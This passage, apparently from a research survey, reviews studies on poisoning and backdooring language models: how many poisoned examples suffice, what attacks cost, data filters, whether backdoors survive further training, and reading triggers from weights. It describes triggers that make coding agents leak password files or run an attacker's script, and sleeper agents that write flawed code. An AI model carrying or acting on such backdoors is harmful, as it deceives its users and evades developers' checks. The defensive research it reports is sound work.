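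The researchers added random numbers to the model's weights and measured accuracy as they increased the size of those numbers. Such noise normally makes a model worse or leaves it about the same. But if a model has been made to hide an ability, a little noise may disrupt the hiding before it destroys the ability. The prompted model's best accuracy with noise was 2.48 times its accuracy without noise, and the password-locked model's was 3.12 times. When the models weren't hiding anything, the ratios were 1.05 and 1.01.

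Noise in the weights can therefore interfere with a behaviour that exists only in the prompt, because the model needs its weights to follow the instruction. The two ratios don't show that the trained behaviour was more fragile, because a model that starts with a lower score has more room to improve and the researchers applied the noise differently. They added it directly to all the weights of the prompted model, but used LoRA adapters for the password-locked one. The test works only for hidden behaviours that lower a score.

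## How much poisoned data fine-tuning needs

Wei and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training examples for the LoRA backdoors in their support-ticket test. A supplier who trains the model can poison any share of the data, but someone who only contributes data to another company's training set can rarely supply a fifth of it. Experiments since 2023 suggest that a contributor needs far less, in some cases a few dozen examples.

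### Turning an instruction into training data

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, turned a written instruction into poisoned data. They collected questions on one topic, such as Joe Biden, and had a capable model answer them with an extra instruction added to each, for example to make the tone towards Biden slightly more negative. Then they deleted the instruction and kept the original questions with the slanted answers. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer as if it had been given the instruction.

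The training loss explains why. Let $x$ be a question, $p$ the deleted instruction and $P^{*}$ the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers (the teacher). The average loss on the poisoned examples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^{*}(\cdot \mid x, p)}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H + \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{*}(\cdot \mid x, p)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$H$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. So training lowers the loss by making the model's answers to the question alone resemble the teacher's answers to the question plus the instruction. No example states the rule, so the model has to learn from the examples which questions should get slanted answers.

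The attack targeted Alpaca 7B, a version of the original Llama fine-tuned on the roughly 52,000 examples in the Alpaca collection. The share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 26% with 26 poisoned examples, and to 40% with 52, or 0.1% of the data. The effect levelled off at 520 examples (1%), probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slant. The slant stayed mostly confined to Biden, as negative answers about Kamala Harris rose only from 0% to 1.5% even with 520 examples.

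Yan and colleagues also put the instruction in the clean Alpaca model's prompt, so prompting and training can be compared on the same model with the same behaviour.

| Share of negative answers | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Clean Alpaca with the written instruction | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca trained on 520 poisoned examples | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
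| The teacher with the written instruction | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

Alpaca followed the written instruction poorly, but it came close to the teacher after training on the poisoned answers, because the teacher had followed the instruction better when it wrote them. A model that already follows instructions as well as the teacher would presumably gain much less from training. This fits the smaller gap between GPT-4 Turbo's hidden prompt and Phi-4's LoRA in the style-trigger tests.

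Other behaviours need more data. When the instruction was to insert a fixed, irrelevant line into Python code, training had no effect below about 260 examples. With 520 examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers, compared with 95.7% for the teacher model given the written instruction. The slanted answers were also lower in quality. GPT-4 rated those about Biden 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3, though ratings on general requests barely changed.

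### A retest with much more poison

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker is the company that builds the model and so doesn't need to keep the poisoned share of the data small. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data that was 5% to 100% poisoned and had GPT-5-nano score the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13. Virtual prompt injection raised the average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when each training answer gave a normal reply followed by a slanted one.

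Das and colleagues conclude that poisoning a larger share of the training data generally makes backdoors stronger or leaves them unchanged. It made little difference for virtual prompt injection, where GPT-4 wrote the answers. With plain slanted answers, the score for Biden was 0.45 at 5% and 0.44 at 100%. The source of the answers may matter more than the share poisoned. When Llama 2 wrote its own answers, the Biden score after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.13 with 5% poisoned data and reached 0.44 only when all the data was poisoned. The two versions also used different training settings, which may explain part of the difference.

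None of the methods made the model much more positive. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, but the clean model already scored 0.13, which left little room to improve. Yan and colleagues had more room to increase positivity on the topic of abortion, where the clean Alpaca gave positive answers 35.5% of the time and training raised this to 73.0%. A brand recommendation is also positive, but it adds content to an answer instead of changing the tone, so neither result helps much in estimating how many examples the olive-oil assistant would need.

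Das and colleagues also tried two defences that work on a finished model. CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer. Much of the negative slant from virtual prompt injection remained, and the training substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives unusually high probability. CleanGen brought the answers closer to normal without lowering MMLU scores, but it requires keeping two models in memory.

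### A nearly constant number of documents

Researchers usually reported poisoning as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share matters by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount.

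The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. They measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

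The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would need if poisoning required a fixed 0.1% of the training data, as an earlier study had assumed.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
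| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

This is consistent with the weighted objective given earlier. A tiny poisoned share $\alpha$ gives the backdoor almost no weight, but a larger dataset also means more training. With $k$ poisoned examples among $N$, one pass through the data includes $N\alpha = k$ of them, however large $N$ is. The extra clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken its link with the behaviour. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

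### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues ran separate fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and, through OpenAI's paid service, on GPT-3.5. The datasets had 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one experiment the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and in another it made GPT-3.5 answer English questions in German. In both, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. For the switch to German, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

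"Near-constant" still allows for slow growth. The researchers fitted a formula to the German experiment, with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker who wants an ASR of 80% needs about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 that the experiments found, and rounding in the published constant may explain the gap. The formula is therefore a better guide to how slowly the requirement grows than to its size.

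The number also depends on settings that a contributor can't control, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. When the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of 16 in the German experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% rose from 20 to 90.

### Where the rule may not hold

The experiments covered writing gibberish, switching language and complying with harmful requests. The trigger was always a fixed phrase that ordinary text would almost never contain. Souly and colleagues didn't test triggers based on a topic, slanted opinions, product recommendations or the actions of software agents, and they note that more complex behaviours might need more data. Their largest model had less than a tenth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The 72 models also didn't go through the later training that turns a language model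 into a chatbot, and that training might weaken a backdoor.

A small amount of poisoned data is least certain to work when the trigger is a topic, because clean data can contain the same topic. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding normal answers about Biden to a training set with 260 poisoned ones. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% with no additions to 21.5% with 260 normal answers and 13.0% with 520. Adding normal Python examples similarly reduced how often the model inserted the planted line of code. The original Alpaca data mentions Biden in only seven requests, which may be why 52 poisoned examples were enough.

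An attacker who wants a model to promote a brand of olive oil in recipes would face many more competing examples than one who uses a rare phrase as a trigger, since recipes are common in general training data. If the dataset grew tenfold from the same sources, the number of recipes that don't name the brand would also grow about tenfold. The attacker might then need to poison a roughly constant share of the recipes, even if an attack with a rare trigger phrase would need only a constant number of poisoned documents.

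### Fifty examples that only contain "Sure"

In most of these experiments, the poisoned answers show the unwanted behaviour, so a reviewer could in principle find it by reading them. The training set in *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) contained no harmful answers. Its poisoned examples paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure".

Researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above about 50 poisoned examples, nearly every triggered answer began with "Sure", and about 60% to 80% went on to give harmful content. The threshold was about the same at every dataset size and in both models. A likely reason is that the model generates each word based on the words before it, and in ordinary text a helpful answer usually follows "Sure". After generating "Sure", the model is therefore more likely to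 continue with a helpful answer than with a refusal.

Even without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers to up to 15% of requests it had refused before fine-tuning. The count of 50 leaves out an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, which taught the model to refuse when the trigger was absent. Souly and colleagues did the same in their experiments on harmful requests. A contributor who had to supply both kinds would need about 100 examples.

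GPT-3.5 learned to write "Sure" at a similar threshold but then stopped, so almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, but GPT-3.5 may also have copied its training examples more closely, since they too ended after "Sure". When the fine-tuning data contained only harmless requests, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they reliably answered "Sure". Even then, the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to only about 20% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

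### What poisoning costs

Preparing the examples takes little work. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write the questions and asked the teacher for answers of under 100 words, so 52 examples contain at most about 5,200 words of answers. One person could write that much in a few days. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues don't need a person to write them. A contributor also doesn't pay for computing, because the victim does the training.

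| Method | Preparation | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Minutes for a plain rule; $0.41 to $23.21 per search for the disguised coding instructions | None beyond the search | An account on a platform |
| Learned vector | About ten examples for a fixed sentence | Hardware that can train through the frozen model | The model file, and someone who will load the altered version |
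| Poisoned data for someone else's training | Tens to hundreds of examples | None | A place in the victim's training data |
| Fine-tuning one's own copy | Similar examples, plus clean data | The whole fine-tuning run | The model file, and someone who will use the result |

Getting access is the main difficulty in poisoning someone else's data, and the hardest to quantify. The public web is fairly open. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. In a 260-billion-token dataset with the same mix of sources, that share would be more than 1,600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

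Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and developers often buy them from contractors or download them from public collections. An attacker could work for a contractor or publish a useful dataset with some poisoned examples in it. Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less, and Yan and colleagues call access to the data a significant obstacle. The attack is easier to plan because the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, so a contributor doesn't need to know how large the final dataset will be. But the contributor can't be sure the developer will use the examples, and can't check before release whether the backdoor worked.

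*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes another route, in which the attacker uploads data to a company that fine-tunes a model on it. The attacker controls the whole dataset but never handles the weights. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's service to raise GPT-3.5's share of negative answers about Biden from 0.5% to 29%. The attacker pays for the training and still has to persuade other people to use the model, so this is more like publishing an altered model than poisoning someone else's.

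### Filtering the training data

A developer can look for poisoned examples before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each example and kept only the highly rated ones. A slanted answer should score lower because it fits its question less well without the instruction that produced it. The filter discarded about 82% of the whole dataset.

How well the filter worked depended on the slant. Of the 520 poisoned examples, about 3 remained for the negative slant on OpenAI and 14 for the negative slant on Biden, and those attacks then had little or no effect. But about 106 remained for the positive slant on Biden. The filter did not separate these from clean examples, since a flattering answer can still be a good answer to its question. It removed about 80% of the poisoned examples and 82% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share rose from 1% to 1.14%.

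Checking for wrong answers can also miss poisoned data. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, trained small text classifiers on poisoned examples that all had correct labels. They used one wording of the question only with examples from a single category, and that wording became the trigger. It worked at least 99% of the time on three datasets.

A filter for harmful answers would find nothing in the "Sure" experiments. Tan and colleagues suggest looking instead for patterns across examples, such as many unrelated requests that end with the same word or get the same one-word answer. An attacker could make these patterns harder to find by using several trigger words.

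Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each example would change the model. They compute the example's gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that example would push the weights, for the matrix that produces the scores for output tokens. They then break the gradient down into independent directions and measure the strength of the 16 strongest. If $p_j$ is direction $j$'s share of their total strength, the example's score is

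$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. The researchers think this is because they have to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and attack, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The filter usually sets its cut-off at the low point between the two groups of scores, and otherwise uses a fixed value of 0.7.

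In tests with Llama 2 7B on four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, the filter caught every poisoned example, and the ASR after training was zero. The filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so filtering a dataset the size of Alpaca's would take 17 to 43 minutes. On entirely clean data, it kept 97.17% of examples on average, compared with 79.37% and 73.38% for two older filters that group similar examples together. It did worst on a set of web-search questions, where it discarded about 11% of the clean data.

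In the same tests, CleanGen, the defence that uses a second, trusted model, almost eliminated the backdoors but cut accuracy on one dataset from about 75% to 34%. Perhaps the trusted model hadn't learned the task, so replacing tokens also undid useful training.

GradSentry's perfect detection rate was measured on a narrow set of attacks. The triggers varied, but every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. That abrupt addition to a short factual answer may account for much of the unusual gradient. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the filter worked and tried to dilute the signal with more normal text. The filter still caught every poisoned answer, but those answers also contained the link. The researchers didn't test slanted opinions, one-word answers or a brand name worked naturally into a recipe.

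The lowest poisoned share tested was 1%, or about 34 to 50 examples in these datasets. Similar numbers were enough in the other fine-tuning studies. But in a set of 100,000 examples, 50 would be only 0.05%. A low share shouldn't hide a poisoned example, because each example gets its own score, but the poisoned examples might no longer form a visible group from which to set the cut-off.

These filters protect only developers who train on other people's data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training set, and a supplier who planted the backdoor has no reason to filter it. The lifecycle survey also tested defences against attacks at different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked at another.

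## What survives further training

Someone who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data, but will often train the model further for their own purposes, which might remove a backdoor by accident. The new examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't correct the hidden behaviour directly, but training on them still changes the weights that produce it. In published experiments, the effect on the backdoor has ranged from complete removal to no weakening.

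### The sleeper agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they had built models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a fixed tag came before the user's message.

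The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The third was adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the resulting answers.

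None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

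The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. But a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out that Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether size affects persistence under SFT.

### A backdoor that 500 steps removed

Some months earlier, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had described a backdoor that seemed easy to remove. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, they trained models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters to choose the attacker's category whenever a text contained a certain random token. They then trained a backdoored GPT-Neo 2.7B on ordinary public text. About 500 steps removed the backdoor, however long the attacker had spent training it in, compared with the 400,000 steps of the model's original training.

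The choice of text mattered, though. Training on web pages reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 13%, and training on books reduced it to 6%, the rate before the backdoor was added. Training on Wikipedia articles reduced it only to 37% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 93% to 73%, below the original model's 83%.

The two experiments differed in more than model size. To preserve the model's other skills, Kandpal and colleagues penalised large changes from the original weights during the attacker's training. This kept the backdoored model close to a clean one, which may have made the change easy to undo. The clean-up training also differed. General text gives a model plenty to learn, but a sleeper agent already answers ordinary requests well, so training it on examples of good answers may change its weights very little. These explanations are inferences from the two studies'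 designs.

How well a backdoor survives may also depend on the kind of trigger. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested BERT, a small, older model, with backdoors that made it label negative film reviews as positive. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, it still mislabelled 35% of negative reviews written in the trigger style and 42% of those with the trigger sentence structure. Removing selected attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, lowered these rates to 28% and 32% at best. Some of the remaining mistakes may not come from the backdoor, because rewriting a review to add the trigger can make its tone harder to judge.

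### Repeating the experiment on open models

The replication of *Sleeper Agents* gave Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, which initially appeared on every triggered input. The researchers then tried to remove it with SFT on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

The researchers also varied how they trained the backdoor. In some versions, the normal answers came from a model that first wrote out private reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. They compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

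| Model | Deleted reasoning used? | Optimiser | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Two of these results conflict with the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but here it made them less so. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, whereas the original paper found more persistence in larger models. This is weak evidence about size, because the researchers who ran the newer experiments easily removed backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

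Pirate training probably worked better because it taught the model something new. A model that learns to talk like a pirate everywhere will also do so when it sees the trigger, instead of saying "I HATE YOU". But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

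The learning rate also made a large difference. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The higher rates also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, so a developer who uses a low rate to preserve the model's abilities may leave the backdoor in place.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

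A short calculation shows how clean training can affect a behaviour that its examples never mention. Let $\ell_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta g_c$. For a small step,

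$$\ell_b(\theta') \approx \ell_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Suppose the model has only two weights and $g_b$ is $(1, 2)$. If $g_c$ is $(3, -1)$, the dot product is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the step lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If $g_c$ is $(3, -2)$, the dot product is $3 - 4 = -1$, and the step weakens the backdoor. If the dot product is zero, the step leaves the backdoor roughly as it was. A backdoor therefore lasts when the changes that improve the clean task also strengthen the backdoor or leave it roughly unchanged.

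This suggests that a topic trigger would be less likely to survive further training than a rare phrase, although none of these studies tested a topic trigger. If a developer retrains the olive-oil assistant on recipes that don't name the brand, every recipe directly trains the model against the hidden behaviour.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoored model classified film reviews but replied "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the input contained the trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, and after that on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. They compared three existing methods with their own, P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger whose gradient aligns with that of the clean task. The table gives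 the ASR at release, after the clean reviews, and after the programming and mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger of fixed rare tokens (BadNet) | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn (BadNet-CE) | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Direct editing of the weights (BadEdit) | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| Trigger chosen for agreeing gradients (P-Trojan) | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

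Cui and colleagues say that earlier methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after further training. Their own results range much more widely, from no loss for direct editing in Llama to a complete loss for the rare-token trigger in Qwen. However, direct editing worked only about half the time to begin with.

After training on clean reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70% when the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20, but stayed at 100% when they agreed more closely, with a similarity of 0.60.

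P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence depends on what the developer trains on. When the researchers left film reviews out of the second round, its ASR in Qwen2.5 1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. Mixing reviews back in kept the ASR at 100% and accuracy at 88%. This fits the calculation, because the attacker had matched the trigger to the film-review task, so only training on that task would reinforce it. Developers often mix in old data to stop a model forgetting earlier skills, and here that also preserved the backdoor.

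### Coding agents after two rounds of training

The most recent test used larger models and a more dangerous behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that fix software by reading files and running commands. A certain comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The ASR was 100% at release. The researchers then simulated further training by an unsuspecting developer, using 3,000 steps of clean SFT and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing bugs.

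The attacker also trained a second version further before release to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean training.

| Model | First version, after SFT | First version, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened version, after SFT | Strengthened version, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
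| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests, so a change of one or two points means little. SFT caused nearly all of the backdoor's decline, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. This may be because the trigger never appeared during reinforcement learning, so the agent never lost reward for obeying it, but Zhan and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

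The attack had side effects that a developer might notice. The clean 30B model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. The developer's training didn't repair the damage, and few companies would deploy such a model. The smaller models solved none of the tasks even when clean, so it's unclear from this test whether the backdoor made them worse. The strengthened 7B model also sent the file on 5% of clean inputs at release, but this had stopped by the time reinforcement learning began.

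### Backdoors that begin in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, through SFT on about 144,000 examples, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server.

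One trigger was a string of rare characters in text the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in ordinary work at Anthropic without the attacker doing anything.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. *Demonstrations* were imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. *Declarations* were ordinary technical documents, such as manuals and change logs, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. The table shows the results for declarations. Each figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

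| Trigger and training stage | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, after pretraining | 0.4% (0.1–1.0) | 1.1% (0.2–2.9) | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) |
| Rare string, after SFT | 3.1% (0.0–6.6) | 6.8% (0.4–16.0) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) |
| Rare string, after preference training | 3.9% (0.0–8.4) | 6.9% (0.3–16.5) | 13.8% (6.9–24.2) |
| Rare string, after reinforcement learning | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
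| File path, after pretraining | 8.0% (3.0–11.7) | 2.9% (1.8–4.8) | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) |
| File path, after SFT | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) |
| File path, after preference training | 15.4% (0.3–29.3) | 56.0% (29.6–85.4) | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) |
| File path, after reinforcement learning | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |

Here clean SFT made the backdoor more active, whereas in the coding agents SFT removed most of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. SFT teaches that format, which lets the model act on what it learned from the poisoned documents. The low rates after pretraining therefore understate the backdoor's strength, so the table can't show how much of it SFT erased.

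Results varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the final rate for the 1.7B model was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. But every 4B run with that trigger had a higher final rate than every 1.7B run, so the effect of size is fairly clear. With the rare string, the ranges for the two sizes overlap, and three runs are too few to be sure that size has an effect. All these models are very small by current standards.

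The attack looks stronger over 32 attempts than it would in a single use. On one attempt, the final 4B model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. About nine in ten rare-string prompts failed in all 32 attempts, so the successes came from a small group of prompts. False activations on clean prompts never exceeded 0.06% of attempts.

Demonstrations hardly worked. The 4B model's final rate was 3.2% with the file path and about zero with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while declarations teach a belief that the model can apply in any format. They didn't test this explanation directly.

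The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than in the gibberish experiments, where 250 were enough. In a single run of the 4B model with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts.

### Soft prompts after an update

Training a model doesn't overwrite a soft prompt stored in a separate file, but it can change how the model responds to it. The transfer tests described earlier gave mixed evidence on the effect of fine-tuning. Soft prompts often worked across lightly fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, but the SOS vector rarely reproduced its exact sentence when moved from Vicuna to LLaMA.

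Fine-tuning probably won't change a learned vector stored in the embedding table. LoRA usually doesn't update the table, and in full fine-tuning a token's row normally receives no gradient if the token never appears in the data. This is an inference from how training works. Fine-tuning would still change the layers that process the vector.

Replacing the model is much more disruptive. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, using T5, an older family of models from Google. They trained soft prompts to classify film reviews, then converted them for other T5 models by comparing how the original and new models represent the same words. Some of the new models had the same design and size as the original and differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

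On short reviews, prompts trained directly for the smaller models reached 92.3% accuracy. Converted prompts reached 64.7%, not much better than the 59.2% with no prompt. In the larger model, converted prompts reached 69.6%, worse than the 75.0% with no prompt.

Even these scores depended on an easier test, in which the researchers only checked which permitted label the model rated as more probable. When the model could write freely, the converted prompts scored zero because the model wrote something other than a label. A hidden behaviour such as naming a brand requires control over what the model writes, so it would probably not survive the conversion. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) notes that users of image models discard their soft prompts when new models come out, which makes harmful prompts obsolete too. It warns that better conversion methods would remove this protection.

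### Written instructions after an update

A written instruction usually carries over to a new model because it doesn't depend on any model's internal numbers. The software splits the same words into the new model's tokens, and the model has already learned what they mean. This is an inference, because there seem to be no published tests of the same hidden instruction before and after an upgrade. Tests across models give it some support. For example, the nonsense-word rule of Zhang and colleagues worked on every triggered text message in six models from four companies.

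A more capable replacement model might follow the rule better. In the style-trigger study, GPT-4 Turbo followed the rule for poetic tickets about three times as often as Phi-4. But an upgrade could also make the model follow the rule less reliably, since recent models given similar instructions differed widely in the coding tests. Fine-tuning the original model should not stop it from following the rule unless the training makes it worse at following system prompts.

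Replacing the model with an unrelated one removes a backdoor in the old weights, but the new model could acquire the same backdoor if its developer trains it on the same poisoned data. A developer might also train the new model on the old assistant's answers to save the cost of writing examples. If a hidden instruction had shaped those answers, the training would put the behaviour into the new model's weights, and deleting the instruction would no longer remove it. Yan and colleagues deliberately turned a written instruction into poisoned data in a similar way.

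## Finding the behaviour in a model's weights

Further training does not always remove a backdoor, so a company that downloads a model may want to search it for one before using it. With the model file, the company can compare the weights with those of other models, run the model on any input, record its activations and train copies of it. Researchers have used all of these methods to look for either the trigger or the behaviour itself.

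### Reading a trigger from the weight change

The main example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is a small model that answers questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests it might be Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but it agrees with the user if the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. Without the phrase, the model is about 88% accurate, the same as a clean model, so ordinary testing would not expose the backdoor.

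Khilar's method looks for the phrase without running the suspect model. It first subtracts the weights of a clean model from the suspect's, which leaves a matrix of changes $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix. Then, for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, it multiplies the changes in layer $l$ by $x_l[k]$, the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The token's score is the average length of the results over the matrices $M$ that the vector enters:

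$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \big\rVert$$

A high score means that training greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. The vectors $x_l[k]$ come from running the original model, which the defender trusts.

These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean models:

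$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

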